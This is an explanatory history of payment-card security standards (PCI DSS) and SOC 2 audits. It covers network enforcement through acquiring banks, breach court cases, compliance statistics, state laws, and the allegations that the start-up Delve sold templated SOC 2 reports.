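Online shopping in the late 1990s gave thieves new places to steal and use card numbers. Visa responded with a security programme for merchants, which it announced in 1999 and first applied in 2001, according to Worldpay's *PCI DSS history*. Mastercard, American Express and Discover followed with their own programmes. Shops that accepted several kinds of card now had to follow several sets of rules, and many struggled to comply.

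The common standard, PCI DSS version 1.0, came out in December 2004. Worldpay, a payment processor, credits it to these four networks and JCB of Japan. But Ciske van Oosten, who runs research on the standard at the telecoms company Verizon, writes in *The History of PCI Security* that Visa developed version 1.0 and released it under its own brand, and that the other networks joined in for later updates. Van Oosten adds that the standard's twelve main requirements were the foundation of Visa's own programmes, which makes this account more plausible.

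In September 2006 the five networks founded the PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains the standard and approves the assessors who check compliance. The council's chief technology officer says in *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report* that it "is not involved with the enforcement of compliance". Each network enforces the standard through its own programme, with its own penalties.

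The networks may have kept enforcement for themselves because the council has no contract with any bank or shop, and so cannot penalize one that ignores the standard. A network's contracts let it fine or expel a bank. Separate enforcement probably also suited the networks commercially, because each could decide how hard to press the merchants whose sales earn it fees.

### How the obligation travels from network to merchant

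Most card payments involve an issuing bank, which gave the customer the card, and an acquiring bank, which collects the money for the merchant. Visa and Mastercard have contracts with both banks but none with the merchant. *Paymentech, L.L.C. v. Landry's Incorporated* (Judge Duncan, 2023) explains that the networks' rules still bind the merchant because the networks' contracts with acquiring banks incorporate them, and so do the acquiring banks' contracts with merchants. This kind of flow-down clause covers almost every shop that takes cards.

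The case concerned Landry's, which runs restaurants, hotels and casinos across the United States. Between May 2014 and December 2015, hackers took data from its payment systems and exposed about 180,000 Visa and Mastercard cards. Landry's hired Mandiant, an investigation firm that the networks had approved. Mandiant found that people could log in to the corporate network from outside without a second proof of identity, and that Landry's had used a shared administrator password without changing it regularly. Mandiant attributed the breach to these failures to follow PCI DSS.

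Visa then charged Landry's acquiring bank, JPMorgan Chase, about $12.5 million. Mastercard charged it about $10.5 million, then reduced that by about $3 million after an appeal. These charges, which the networks call assessments, came to roughly $110 per exposed card. Chase billed Landry's for them. According to CU Times' *Merchant Tries to Do Endrun Around Its Data Breach Obligation* (2023), Landry's contract with Chase required it to repay any assessment that resulted from breaking the rules or from the loss of card data alone.

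Landry's argued that the charges were unlawful penalties because they compensated the issuing banks and not the networks, but the court disagreed. Issuing banks have to refund fraudulent purchases, replace cards and watch the accounts at risk, and the networks must pass what they collect on to those banks, apart from a management fee. Landry's also failed to recover the money from Visa and Mastercard, with which it had no contract.

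Visa calculates its assessments with a formula that Chief Justice Sudderth, in *Visa Inc. v. Sally Beauty Holdings, Inc.*, a Texas appeal of 2021, describes in words. In symbols it is

*A* = *F* + *n* × *e*,

where *F* is based on the extra counterfeit fraud on the exposed accounts, *n* is the number of eligible accounts and *e* is a fixed sum of about $2.50 to $7 per account for the issuing banks' expenses. If hackers expose a million eligible accounts, the second term alone comes to between $2.5 million and $7 million. Visa applies the formula only if the merchant was breaking PCI DSS in a way that could have helped the hackers and the estimated cost to issuing banks exceeds a threshold. It also caps what an acquiring bank can owe, at a percentage of the bank's yearly card volume.

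The acquiring bank has to pay the card networks' charges even if it cannot recover the money from the merchant. The networks' rules leave that recovery to the contract between merchant and bank. Manatt's *Retailer Wins Lawsuit Against Its Merchant Processor* describes a breach at the retailer Spec's while it was out of compliance. First Data, the processor between Spec's and its bank, withheld $6.2 million of the retailer's card takings to cover the charges. Spec's won in court, although it had promised to compensate First Data if Spec's broke network rules.

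Merchants also pass card data to service providers, such as the companies that run online checkouts. Visa's *Account information security program and PCI* makes the acquiring bank responsible for these companies too. Mastercard will not complete a provider's registration until the provider proves its compliance, and it removes non-compliant providers from a public list. Removal could hurt a checkout company more than a fine, because all of its customers are merchants or banks.

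A network can also fine a bank when one of its merchants has not proved compliance, even if nothing has gone wrong. On 1 October 2007 Visa began fining American acquiring banks $25,000 a month for each such merchant with at least six million Visa transactions a year, according to Electronic Payments International's *Many merchants are slow to meet security requirements in the US*. A bank with ten of these merchants would have owed $3 million a year. The share of large merchants that had not proved compliance fell from 64% in December 2006 to 35% in late October 2007. Among medium-sized merchants, for which the fine was $5,000 a month, it fell from 85% to 57%.

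Most of that decline probably came before the first fines were due, so the deadline and the threat of fines seem to have caused much of it. Visa had no comparison group, and some merchants would have finished their security projects in those months anyway. Even so, merchants responded much faster than suppliers did when the American carmakers asked them for ISO 14001.

Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures* (2025) sets similar charges today. If a merchant with more than a million transactions a year fails to comply with its programme, Mastercard can charge the bank up to $25,000 for the first violation. The limit doubles with each further violation in the same calendar year, reaching $200,000 for the fourth, so four violations can cost the bank up to $375,000. Mastercard can also have the merchant's card account terminated, which would force many shops to close.

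### Who needs an assessor and who fills in a questionnaire

Every merchant that handles card data must comply with PCI DSS, but the proof it must give depends mainly on how many transactions it processes. The table lists Mastercard's merchant levels. Mastercard also places any merchant that meets Visa's criteria for Level 1, 2 or 3 at that level or higher.

| Level | Yearly Mastercard and Maestro transactions | Proof of compliance |
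|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 6 million | Full assessment and report every year |
| 2 | More than 1 million, up to 6 million | Questionnaire every year, in some cases with an approved assessor |
| 3 | More than 20,000 and up to 1 million online | Questionnaire every year, with no proof owed to Mastercard |
| 4 | All other merchants | Questionnaire optional under Mastercard's rules, with no proof owed to Mastercard |

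Under the 2025 rules, a Level 1 merchant can have its full assessment done by either an outside firm that the council has approved or an employee whom the council has certified. Mastercard also lets an executive of the merchant sign the report unless the law forbids it, according to *Site Data Protection Program and PCI*, a page on its website. When an outside assessor does the work, the merchant usually pays, as the audited company does for ISO 9001. Mastercard recommends, but does not require, changing the individual assessor from time to time.

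Mastercard planned a stricter rule that would have made all Level 2 merchants pay for an outside assessor by the end of 2010, but withdrew it, according to American Banker's *MasterCard Revises Level 2 Merchant PCI Measure*. From June 2011, these merchants could use a certified employee instead (Mastercard, 2021). The 2025 rules require an outside assessor or certified employee only for three types of questionnaire, which mainly apply to online sellers and merchants with more complicated systems.

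The levels apply the closest checks to the merchants that handle the most card transactions. In 2007 about 1,200 American merchants at the top two levels handled some two-thirds of all Visa transactions, so Visa could cover most of its business by putting pressure on a small number of firms. A corner shop has to follow the same standard, but its compliance may never be checked. Mastercard leaves the oversight of small merchants to the acquiring bank, which must show that it has a programme for managing the risk.

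Both networks waive the yearly proof of compliance even for large merchants if they handle at least 75% of their transactions through chip-reading terminals or certain other secure technologies. Mastercard also requires that the merchant has had no known breach in the past three years and has a tested plan for responding to one. Merchants that receive the waiver must still comply with PCI DSS.

Banks have the easiest terms. Mastercard requires issuing and acquiring banks to comply with PCI DSS or with ISO/IEC 27001, a general standard for managing information security, but does not require them to prove that they comply.

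### What an assessor checks and what version 4 changed

PCI DSS is far more specific than ISO 9001. Version 3.2.1, in force from 2019 to March 2024, had twelve main requirements. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* breaks these down into 252 detailed requirements and 417 test procedures. For example, a company had to keep its access logs for at least a year, with the latest three months ready for immediate analysis. An assessor could check this by asking for a log from ten weeks earlier. Other rules covered default passwords, the encryption of card numbers and yearly tests of whether the company's network could be broken into.

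The assessor's long report comes with a proof of compliance, which Sudderth describes as a three-page summary with one checkbox for each of the twelve main requirements. The assessor and the merchant both sign the summary, and the merchant acknowledges that it must remain fully compliant at all times.

The council published version 4.0 in March 2022. It was the largest change since 2004, with 64 new requirements, according to Verizon Business (2023). The previous version expired on 31 March 2024, and version 4.0.1, which made minor corrections, replaced 4.0 at the end of 2024. Companies had until 31 March 2025 to meet the last of the new requirements, Verizon said in a press release.

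Version 4 puts more emphasis on whether a control achieves its purpose. Under the "customised approach", a company can meet many requirements with its own method if it can show an assessor that the method achieves the stated objective. This suits companies with unusual systems and skilled staff, but assessors must use more judgement than they would with a checklist.

Some of the new rules deal with a kind of theft that older versions largely missed. Online shops load scripts (small programs) from outside companies such as advertisers and analytics firms. A hacker who alters one of these scripts can copy a card number as the customer types it, before the shop has stored or encrypted anything. In 2018 thieves used this method on an airline's website and affected 380,000 transactions. Companies must now list and authorise the scripts on their payment pages and watch them for changes.

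Verizon's report includes a count by Source Defense, which sells protection against such attacks. In early 2024, Source Defense found almost 130,000 third-party scripts on 7,075 websites, about 52,000 of them on payment pages. The company benefits from a high count, but even a much lower one would mean that many shops let other companies' code run beside the card form.

### How many companies stay compliant

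Verizon sells PCI DSS assessments and has published the best-known figures on compliance since 2010. Its data come from interim assessments, which companies undergo some months before their final annual assessment. A company counts as fully compliant if every control that applies to it is in place at the interim assessment. Nearly all the companies in the data had passed an earlier assessment.

| Year | Fully compliant at the interim check | Average share of controls not in place |
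|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

The right-hand column shows that companies in 2023 lacked fewer controls on average than companies in 2016, the best year for full compliance. This suggests that the 2023 figure in the middle column does not reflect a collapse. It looks like one because people often quote that column as if it were the share of merchants that obey the standard.

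The two columns can differ because full compliance means meeting every requirement at once. If a company has a 99.5% chance of meeting any one of the 252 requirements on a given day, and lapses are independent, it will be fully compliant on only about 28% of days. Real lapses tend to come in groups, since a neglected system usually breaks several rules at once, but the example shows how a well-run company can fail.

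The figures also come from a small and changing group of companies. Verizon's percentages and its totals of requirements checked are consistent with about 35 companies in 2022 and 65 in 2023, so 32.4% in 2022 would be 11 companies and 14.3% in 2023 would be 9. The samples are not random, because they contain only clients of the six firms that supplied data, and Verizon warns that they may not be representative. Even with random samples of this size, the true share could plausibly have been from 19% to 49% in 2022 and from 8% to 25% in 2023.

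The rise to 43.4% in 2020 had a similar weakness. Verizon's *The state of compliance* (2022) attributes the rise to the Asia-Pacific region, where companies did much better than elsewhere and whose share of the data grew from 9.3% to 23% that year. For 2023, Verizon suggests that the work of moving to version 4 distracted companies from keeping up with version 3.2.1, a reasonable guess that can't be tested with the data. The 2023 figure appears to be the latest in the series, and it doesn't measure compliance with version 4.

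The series is better evidence of how companies behave between assessments. In every year but two, most of the companies Verizon studied had let at least one control lapse by the interim check, although they had agreed to maintain them all. Security Magazine (2015) reported that many firms upgrade their security only as the yearly check approaches. Verizon wrote that year that passing proves only that a company could "demonstrate compliance at that moment" for the sample the assessor examined (quoted in Digital Transactions).

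### Are the banks too lenient?

Park and Hastings (2025), in *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS*, blame low compliance on weak enforcement. Acquiring banks police merchants but also earn money from them, so a bank that punishes a merchant risks losing a client. Park and Hastings recommend that an independent body monitor merchants and publish the names of those that do not comply. They prefer publicity to heavier fines, which might drive merchants to stop taking cards.

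As evidence, they compare PCI DSS with three sets of legal rules: HIPAA, which protects health data in the United States, and the European Union's GDPR on personal data and NIS2 on cybersecurity. They find that stronger enforcement goes with greater success. They give PCI DSS a success rate of 32%, against 92% for HIPAA, 87% for GDPR and 70% for NIS2, but the four percentages measure different things.

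The PCI DSS rate is Verizon's figure for 2022, the share of companies without a single lapse. For HIPAA and GDPR, Park and Hastings had no such data and used a formula based on the number of penalties:

success rate = 1 − 10,000 × (penalty cases ÷ organisations covered).

This formula cannot show that strong enforcement works, because the score rises when regulators punish fewer companies. In 2022 European regulators imposed 493 GDPR penalties among about 36.7 million companies, which gives GDPR a score of 87%. If they had punished ten times as many companies, it would have scored minus 34%, and if they had punished none, it would have scored 100%. The multiplier of 10,000 is also arbitrary. With 1,000 in its place, GDPR would score almost 99%.

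The NIS2 figure is a forecast that 19 of the 27 EU countries would pass the directive into national law by the end of 2025. It does not measure how many companies comply, since a country can pass the law before any company has changed its security.

Park and Hastings also cite surveys of companies' compliance with GDPR. Only 30% of companies in 2018, and 42% in 2019, could answer people's requests for their own data within the one-month legal deadline. Those rates are much closer to Verizon's than to 87%, which removes most of the contrast the argument depends on. They do not establish that the two sets of rules work equally well, because the GDPR surveys measure compliance with a single duty, while Verizon's rates cover hundreds of security controls.

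The comparison of penalties is also flawed because it leaves out the assessments that follow a breach. Park and Hastings take the maximum for PCI DSS to be $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year, from the blogs of security vendors. Landry's had to cover about $20 million in assessments, nearly seventeen times that annual maximum. The European fines can still be far larger for a company the size of Meta, but PCI DSS penalties can be more severe than Park and Hastings suggest.

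Their point about the banks still holds despite these objections, because it depends on contracts and not on the percentages. An acquiring bank has a reason to police its merchants, since the networks charge it first. But if its contract lets it recover the money from the merchant, it loses only when the merchant cannot pay or wins in court, as Spec's did. A bank therefore has more to fear from a breach at a small shop that would go bankrupt than from one at a large chain. Yet the networks ask for the least proof from small merchants, and Visa's *Security compliance* says Visa may excuse the bank when a small merchant with an approved security measure suffers a breach.

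A fairer test would compare similar merchants at strict and lenient banks. Visa's 2007 campaign is the closest available substitute, and it suggests that pressure on banks can quickly increase the number of merchants that submit proof of compliance. It does not show whether those merchants were also harder to hack.

### Sally Beauty passes an assessment and is hacked

Sally Beauty, an American chain of beauty-supply shops, was hacked twice in just over a year. The company underwent an assessment between the two hacks, in October 2014, and signed a statement that it complied with PCI DSS, according to Visa's account in the Texas case. After the second hack, in 2015, an approved investigator found that the company had been breaking some of the standard's rules and that this had let the hackers in. Visa charged Sally Beauty's bank, Fifth Third, $14.3 million, and the company reimbursed the bank.

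Sally Beauty then sued Visa to get the money back. Visa countersued for fraud, alleging that the October statement had deliberately or recklessly misrepresented both Sally Beauty's compliance at the time and its intention to stay compliant. The trial court sided with Sally Beauty on both claims. The appeals court reversed both decisions, but on the fraud claim it decided only that Visa could proceed. It made no finding on whether Sally Beauty had complied in October 2014.

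If Visa is right, the assessment was wrong from the start, and the assessor either missed the failings or did not learn of them. Sally Beauty may instead have complied in October and let its controls lapse over the following months, as most companies in Verizon's data do. Better auditors would help with a mistaken assessment, but a lapse calls for checks throughout the year.

Visa may waive a financial assessment if the investigation finds no evidence of non-compliance before or during the breach, but a certificate issued months earlier is not enough. An investigator who already knows how the hackers got in can look straight at the control that failed. PCI DSS has hundreds of requirements and most companies have lapses, so the investigator will often find one. Visa counts only lapses that could have helped the hackers, which limits this advantage of hindsight but doesn't remove it.

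The same difficulty affects statistics on breaches. Van Oosten told eWeek in 2018 that only 8.4% of organisations with a confirmed card breach had met the logging and monitoring requirement when they were breached. In Verizon's interim assessments for 2023, about 60% of companies met it. Good monitoring may well prevent breaches or stop them early, but part of the difference may arise because investigators probably examine a hacked company more strictly than assessors examine a paying client.

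### States write the standard into law

A few American states later wrote parts of PCI DSS into law. Minnesota's Plastic Card Security Act (2007) adopted one of the standard's central rules, which bars merchants from keeping the full contents of a card's magnetic stripe, its security code or its PIN data after the bank authorises a purchase. The Act allows 48 hours for debit payments made with a PIN. A merchant that breaks this rule and suffers a breach must repay the banks' costs.

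Nevada went further with Senate Bill 227 (2009), which requires businesses that accept payment cards in the state to comply with the current version of PCI DSS, so the council changes the legal requirement in Nevada whenever it revises the standard. In return, a company that complies is not liable for damages after a breach unless gross negligence or intentional misconduct caused the breach.

Washington's House Bill 1149 (2010) addresses disputes like Sally Beauty's. It makes card processors and businesses with more than six million card transactions a year liable for the cost of replacing cards if their carelessness leads to a breach. But it exempts a company that passed its yearly assessment within the twelve months before the breach, and for this purpose nobody can revoke the assessment afterwards. A large retailer could be safe from the banks' claims under the statute and still owe millions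 under its card contract, because Visa relies on the investigation after the breach rather than the earlier assessment.

The card networks had already made PCI DSS compulsory when these states passed their laws, and the laws mainly changed who could recover money after a breach. ISO 9001 developed in the opposite order in Europe, where the law gave companies a reason to certify before many customers asked them to.

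### The losses that the networks police

The networks had their greatest success in getting merchants to stop storing the data that Minnesota made it illegal to keep, including the contents of the magnetic stripe, which thieves can use to make counterfeit cards. American Banker's *Visa Updates PCI Compliance Data* reports that all of the largest American merchants, about 1,252 companies, had confirmed that their payment systems did not store prohibited data. Some of these confirmations may have been wrong, but no other standard in this history has reached every large firm in its market. The rule was easy to state and check, and every large retailer needed to accept Visa cards.

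Visa and Mastercard had good reason to insist on PCI DSS, because the issuing banks that bear most of the direct cost of card fraud are their customers, and because the networks depend on people trusting their cards. For the same reasons, they require less proof of compliance when the expected loss is lower. Both networks excuse a merchant from yearly validation if it moves to chip terminals, which make counterfeiting harder, even though its other systems may be no safer than before.

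PCI DSS protects card data and the systems connected to them. A retailer can comply fully while leaving its customers' purchase histories or home addresses exposed on a separate system. Mastercard's rules for its own banks similarly require security controls for card data but only recommend them for other confidential information. The money that the networks collect after a breach goes to the issuing banks, and customers get none of it for the time they spend changing passwords and calling the bank.

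## 1992 to today: SOC 2 replaces a misused audit report and meets the same trouble

SOC 2 is the American accountants' report on how companies protect other firms' data. It usually covers cloud providers, payroll processors and firms that sell software over the internet. Like ISO 9001, it spread from customer to supplier, with no gatekeeper to enforce it as Visa and Mastercard enforce PCI DSS. The accountants' institute created it to replace SAS 70, an older report that companies had turned into a sales tool.

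### A report for auditors becomes a security badge

In 1992 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) issued Statement on Auditing Standards No. 70 (SAS 70) for audits of companies that outsource work such as payroll. If a manufacturer pays an outside firm to run its payroll, the manufacturer's auditor needs to know whether that firm calculates wages correctly, because wages are a large item in the accounts. But the payroll firm may have 300 customers, and it can't open its offices to 300 auditors. SAS 70 let the firm hire one auditor to examine its controls and write a report that its customers' auditors could rely on.

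Tommie Singleton's *Understanding the New SOC Reports* (ISACA, 2011) explains that SAS 70 covered only controls that mattered to customers' financial statements. It also had no standard list of controls. The payroll firm's managers chose which controls the auditor would test, and the rules forbade the auditor to choose them. Another auditor reading the report could probably notice a missing control, but few other readers could.

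The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting frauds at Enron and other companies, brought SAS 70 reports many more readers. Managers of public companies now had to assess their controls over financial reporting, including controls over outsourced work. In ACM Queue's *Box Their SOXes Off*, John Bostick, whose company dbaDIRECT managed databases for large corporations, wrote that some customers insisted on a SAS 70 audit and warned that a supplier who refused might disqualify itself. The work occupied eight to ten dbaDIRECT employees, most of them for about half a day and a few for a couple of weeks.

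Bostick also wrote, wrongly, that the audit gave a company "official federal paperwork". The AICPA is a private professional body. If a chief executive who had been through several of these audits could make that mistake, his customers were unlikely to know better.

Suppliers soon found that prospective customers worried most about security, and that a SAS 70 report reassured them. Singleton gives the example of a hospital that outsources its pharmacy and wants assurance about patients' privacy, which SAS 70 did not cover. Large companies posted their reports online as a "seal of approval". The security executive Lenny Zeltser writes in *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox* that by the late 2000s sellers were advertising themselves as "SAS 70 certified", although SAS 70 was neither a certification nor a security standard. The research firm Gartner called the misuse "deceptive and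 harmful".

A data centre, for example, could have an auditor test its door locks and visitor logs but not its backups, and truthfully advertise a clean report. Customers relied on such reports as proof of security, even though the auditor had tested only the controls the company chose.

### What a SOC 2 report contains

The AICPA replaced SAS 70 with three reports, which accountants began to issue in 2011. SOC 1 kept the original focus on controls that affect customers' accounts. SOC 2 covered security and related subjects, and SOC 3 was a short version for the public. Chris Halterman, an Ernst & Young executive who chaired an AICPA task force on the subject, introduced SOC 2 to the profession in the Journal of Accountancy article *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011). The article presented SOC 2 both as an answer to customers' needs and as an opportunity for accountants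 to sell more services.

An auditor now measures the company's controls against published criteria in up to five categories.

| Category | What a customer might want to know |
|---|---|
| Security | Can people without permission get into the system? |
| Availability | Does the system run when the company has promised that it will? |
| Processing integrity | Does it process data completely and correctly? |
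| Confidentiality | Does the company protect business information that it agreed to keep secret? |
| Privacy | Does it collect, use and delete personal information as promised? |

None of the categories deals specifically with the behaviour of an AI model.

The company describes its system and lists the controls it uses to meet the criteria. Its managers sign a statement that the description is fair and the controls are suitable. The auditor gives an opinion on both claims. In a Type I report, the auditor considers whether the controls exist and would work as designed. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, and lists the tests and results.

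Patrick McKenzie, a software entrepreneur who once had to run a compliance programme, gives an example of such a test in his podcast *Delve into compliance theatre*. A company says that it recovers laptops from employees who leave, because a laptop sold on eBay may still hold customers' data. The auditor asks how many people left during the period, and the company produces a spreadsheet with 117 names. The auditor picks nine and asks for the date each laptop came back. If one never did, the auditor records an exception, meaning a case in which the control failed. The company may explain that it had encrypted the disk, and the auditor has to judge how much the lapse matters. A report can contain exceptions and still give a favourable opinion.

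The auditor has to choose the rows, because a company that chose them could leave out anything it wanted to hide. If 12 of the 117 laptops are missing, a random sample of nine has about a 64% chance of including at least one of them. If only two are missing, the chance falls to about 15%. A test of this size is therefore fairly good at finding a careless company but likely to miss an occasional lapse.

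SOC 2 fixed the largest gap in SAS 70 by supplying criteria and making managers responsible for the description of their system. But the audited company still picks the auditor and decides which services and which of the five categories the report covers, whether to get Type I or Type II, and how long the test period lasts. Halterman wrote in 2011 that there was no generally accepted minimum period. McKenzie considers six to twelve months usual and three months rather aggressive. Zeltser says these choices tempt software companies to leave their weakest processes out of the report and to schedule the test period to avoid times when their controls worked poorly.

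The AICPA also tried to stop companies from using the reports as advertisements again. SOC 2 reports go only to customers, regulators and others who know enough to understand them, and Singleton advised companies that wanted something for marketing to buy a SOC 3 report instead. Companies kept their SOC 2 reports confidential but advertised that they had them.

### Software firms pass the demand to their suppliers

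McKenzie calls SOC 2 "viral" because a company's own audit gives it a reason to ask for its suppliers' reports, as with ISO 9001. Suppose a company's controls require all its vendors to have SOC 2 reports. Asking only the five vendors that hold sensitive data might be enough for security, but asking every vendor is easier than documenting a reason for each one left out.

Software then made it almost effortless to ask suppliers for assurance. Employees once emailed questionnaires to suppliers and chased the replies. According to McKenzie, the programs companies use to approve and pay suppliers can now request SOC 2 documents automatically, which helped spread the demand from the largest corporations to start-ups. A founder may first hear of SOC 2 when another start-up offers a $15,000 trial contract and asks for the report.

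McKenzie's own small company recently received one such request. It has no SOC 2 report, so he asked for an exemption. He hints that nobody involved in hiring him had known the request would go out. A buyer who deliberately requires a report may well refuse to deal without one, but a request sent by a default setting may not reflect anyone's decision. A large number of requests is therefore weak evidence that buyers would turn away suppliers who lack a report.

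The loudest claims about demand for SOC 2 come from companies that profit from it. *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what’s actually killing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Scytale, which sells compliance services, advertised on billboards and a truck with an LED screen during New York's Tech Week in June 2026. The message was that a prospect had just asked for SOC 2 and the reader didn't have it. AI start-ups may be losing deals, as Scytale wanted them to believe, but an advertisement doesn't show how many. Delve, a compliance start-up, has claimed more than 1,700 customers, which is slightly better evidence because those firms paid for something, but Delve also sold help with other standards and with privacy law.

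People with less to sell describe a similar market. Zeltser calls SOC 2 the baseline expectation for software companies that sell to large enterprises. Accountants quoted in Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* say that many clients want the report because their contracts with business partners require it. SOC 2 has therefore very probably reached the stage at which contracts require it. It is harder to establish whether a software firm without a report loses most of its market. Surveys of sellers can settle this only if they also count sales made without one.

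### Quick reports and the auditors who sign them

Companies such as Vanta and Drata sell software that prepares a client for a SOC 2 audit. It connects to the client's systems, collects evidence and shows the auditor which controls are in place. Before these tools existed, a client might have sent the auditor dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets. Zeltser says the tools made SOC 2 affordable for small companies, but adds that many of the new customers mainly wanted to pass a yes-or-no check.

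In February 2026 the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's magazine, warned that quick, cheap reports could ruin the reputation of SOC 2. Dozens of vendors sold tools for obtaining these reports, and some promised results in weeks or even hours. Most of the vendors aren't accounting firms and aren't allowed to sign a report, so they send clients to firms that are. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, told the magazine that any five reports from some suppliers would be identical except for the client's logo. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, said that mid-sized audit firms faced intense pressure to cut their fees.

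O'Brien and Linton both work for firms that compete with the cheap providers, so they have a commercial reason to complain. The vendors reply that they have made SOC 2 more accessible and efficient. A lower price doesn't prove that an audit was bad, because software can save auditors many hours. Identical reports on fifty different companies would be much better evidence of bad audits.

The referrals also make the auditee-pays problem worse, because an auditor who fails one client may lose many. Suppose a software vendor sends an audit firm 200 clients a year and advertises that nobody fails. If the auditor fails one of them, the vendor may send the other 199 elsewhere next year. The vendor is in effect a second customer with more power over the auditor than the client has, and the audit report does not name it.

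The AICPA addressed such arrangements in April 2026, in Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*. Auditors may be unable to stay objective if they get a large share of their clients from one vendor or accept the vendor's deadlines. Some vendors sell the audit as part of a package and set the auditor's fee, but the AICPA's code requires the auditor to set it. The article also describes contracts that make auditors pay the vendor for access to evidence, or that include mutual non-disparagement clauses that could stop an auditor from telling a client about a problem. Auditors who can't reduce such threats to an acceptable level must turn the work down.

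These were interpretations of existing rules, and the difficulty is enforcing them. A firm that gets most of its income from one vendor will find it hard to conclude that it should give that income up.

### The allegations against Delve

Between the two warnings, an anonymous writer accused the start-up Delve of faking compliance on a large scale. Delve promised to use AI to get companies through SOC 2 and similar checks in days. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar had founded it in 2023 after leaving MIT. It went through Y Combinator, which invests in and trains start-ups, and raised $32 million in July 2025 at a valuation of $300 million.

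In late December 2025 somebody emailed several hundred Delve clients, saying that a publicly accessible spreadsheet linked to their audit reports and that the reports were fraudulent. Kaushik told clients that the document had been exposed by human error, that the reports were drafts and that the accusations were false. In March, DeepDelver (2026) published *Delve*, a long analysis of the files. The writer, who used a pseudonym, worked for a former Delve client and had compared notes with people at other client companies.

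#### What the leaked files show

The leak contained 494 SOC 2 reports. DeepDelver searched them and found the same clumsy sentence about security software in 493 and another sentence, with a grammatical mistake, in 492.

Many later accounts overstated this result. Corporate Compliance Insights, for instance, reported that 493 of the 494 reports were nearly identical, but the search showed only that those 493 shared one sentence. DeepDelver also alleges that the reports differed only in a few items supplied by the client, such as a short company description and a network diagram, but the figure of 493 does not measure that.

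The 259 Type II reports are more troubling, because for these the auditor is supposed to have tested each control over a period of time. According to DeepDelver, all 259 contained the same test results. Each stated that the auditor could not test the response to security incidents because there had been none, and that sentence was missing the same word in every report. Each also recorded no significant changes among key personnel and no departing customers.

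McKenzie didn't find this credible. He reasoned that if the 250 or so companies had about 20 employees each and 8% of staff left in a year, around 100 people should have left in three months. This slightly overstates the case, since the reports mentioned only significant changes to key personnel, which might not include a junior employee's departure. But the argument holds at a much lower rate. If each company had a 5% chance of such a change in the period, and the chances were independent, the probability that none of the 259 had one would be less than two in a million. At 1% per company, it would be about 7%. For the statement to be true of all of them, the companies would have needed extremely stable management.

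Some files suggested a worse problem than copied text. The draft already contained the auditor's tests, their results and a favourable conclusion before the client had filled in the description, the diagram or the signature. An auditor can write a test in advance, but cannot know its result before learning what system the client runs.

#### Delve's denial

In *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve denied that it conducted audits or issued reports. It said that it collected information and gave clients a draft to edit, and that licensed auditors then tested the controls and issued the final report. The table lists the main disputes and the evidence that could help resolve them.

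| Allegation | Delve's answer | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Delve produced the reports from one template | Similar wording is normal, and auditors supply the templates | Final reports for several clients, side by side |
| Conclusions came before evidence | Auditors test the controls independently and decide what the final report says | The auditors' dated working papers |
| Delve supplied invented evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never happened | These were templates for clients to correct and complete | Whether the meetings took place |
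| Auditors approved reports without checking, and operated from India behind American addresses | The firms are independent, accredited and established | Licence records and the hours worked on each audit |

Delve's best defence is that the leaked files were drafts. If an auditor deleted the prepared conclusions and wrote new ones after testing, identical drafts would be sloppy but not fraudulent. DeepDelver alleges that the auditors simply signed what Delve gave them, and that two firms handled more than 99% of Delve's clients over six months. Comparing the drafts with the signed reports would do much to settle the dispute.

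As McKenzie accepts, companies that use the same cloud services and follow the same criteria will have similar controls, and accountants have good reason to reuse standard wording. The template argument is weaker for conclusions. A result such as "no customer left" describes one company during one period, and a draft that already contains it makes it easy for a busy auditor to accept it without checking.

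McKenzie also argues that real audits produce plenty of evidence, such as emails about missing laptops and records of hours worked. Delve could have described this evidence in general terms without exposing any client, but its first response didn't. That is a reason for suspicion but far from proof, since companies that expect lawsuits often say little. McKenzie disclosed that the podcast had carried advertisements for Vanta, a possible competitor of Delve.

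DeepDelver admits that its own company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate, because it had no time to rewrite them. The company then sent customers questionnaire answers based on those policies, claiming a 200-hour penetration test (an attempted break-in by hired experts) that never took place. "We kept our mouths shut," DeepDelver writes. This admission makes the account more believable on some points, since it embarrasses the writer. It also shows that at least one client took part in misleading its customers, whatever Delve did.

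#### What followed

Delve offered clients free new audits and penetration tests and said it would label its templates more clearly. In April, Kaushik admitted in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve was removing some audit firms from its network and halting any automation that touched the audit process. Kaushik did not admit that Delve had written auditors' conclusions or faked evidence.

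Kaushik also said the company was the victim of a targeted cyberattack by someone who had bought its product under false pretences. In December he had blamed human error for the exposed document. Both could be true if an attacker copied a file that an employee had left open. But even if an attack explains how the spreadsheet got out, it has no bearing on whether the audits were sound. Kaushik's statement supports DeepDelver on one point by identifying the leaked document as Delve's own audit-tracking spreadsheet.

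Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, which Kocalar described as "parting ways", according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Delve then appeared in a lawsuit about Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Mercor had confirmed a data breach through software called LiteLLM, Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. Contractors whose data Mercor held filed at least five suits within a week, and one sought to hold Delve liable along with LiteLLM and others, according to Newsham and Rollet (2026) in *Mercor hit with 5 contractor lawsuits in a week over data breach*.

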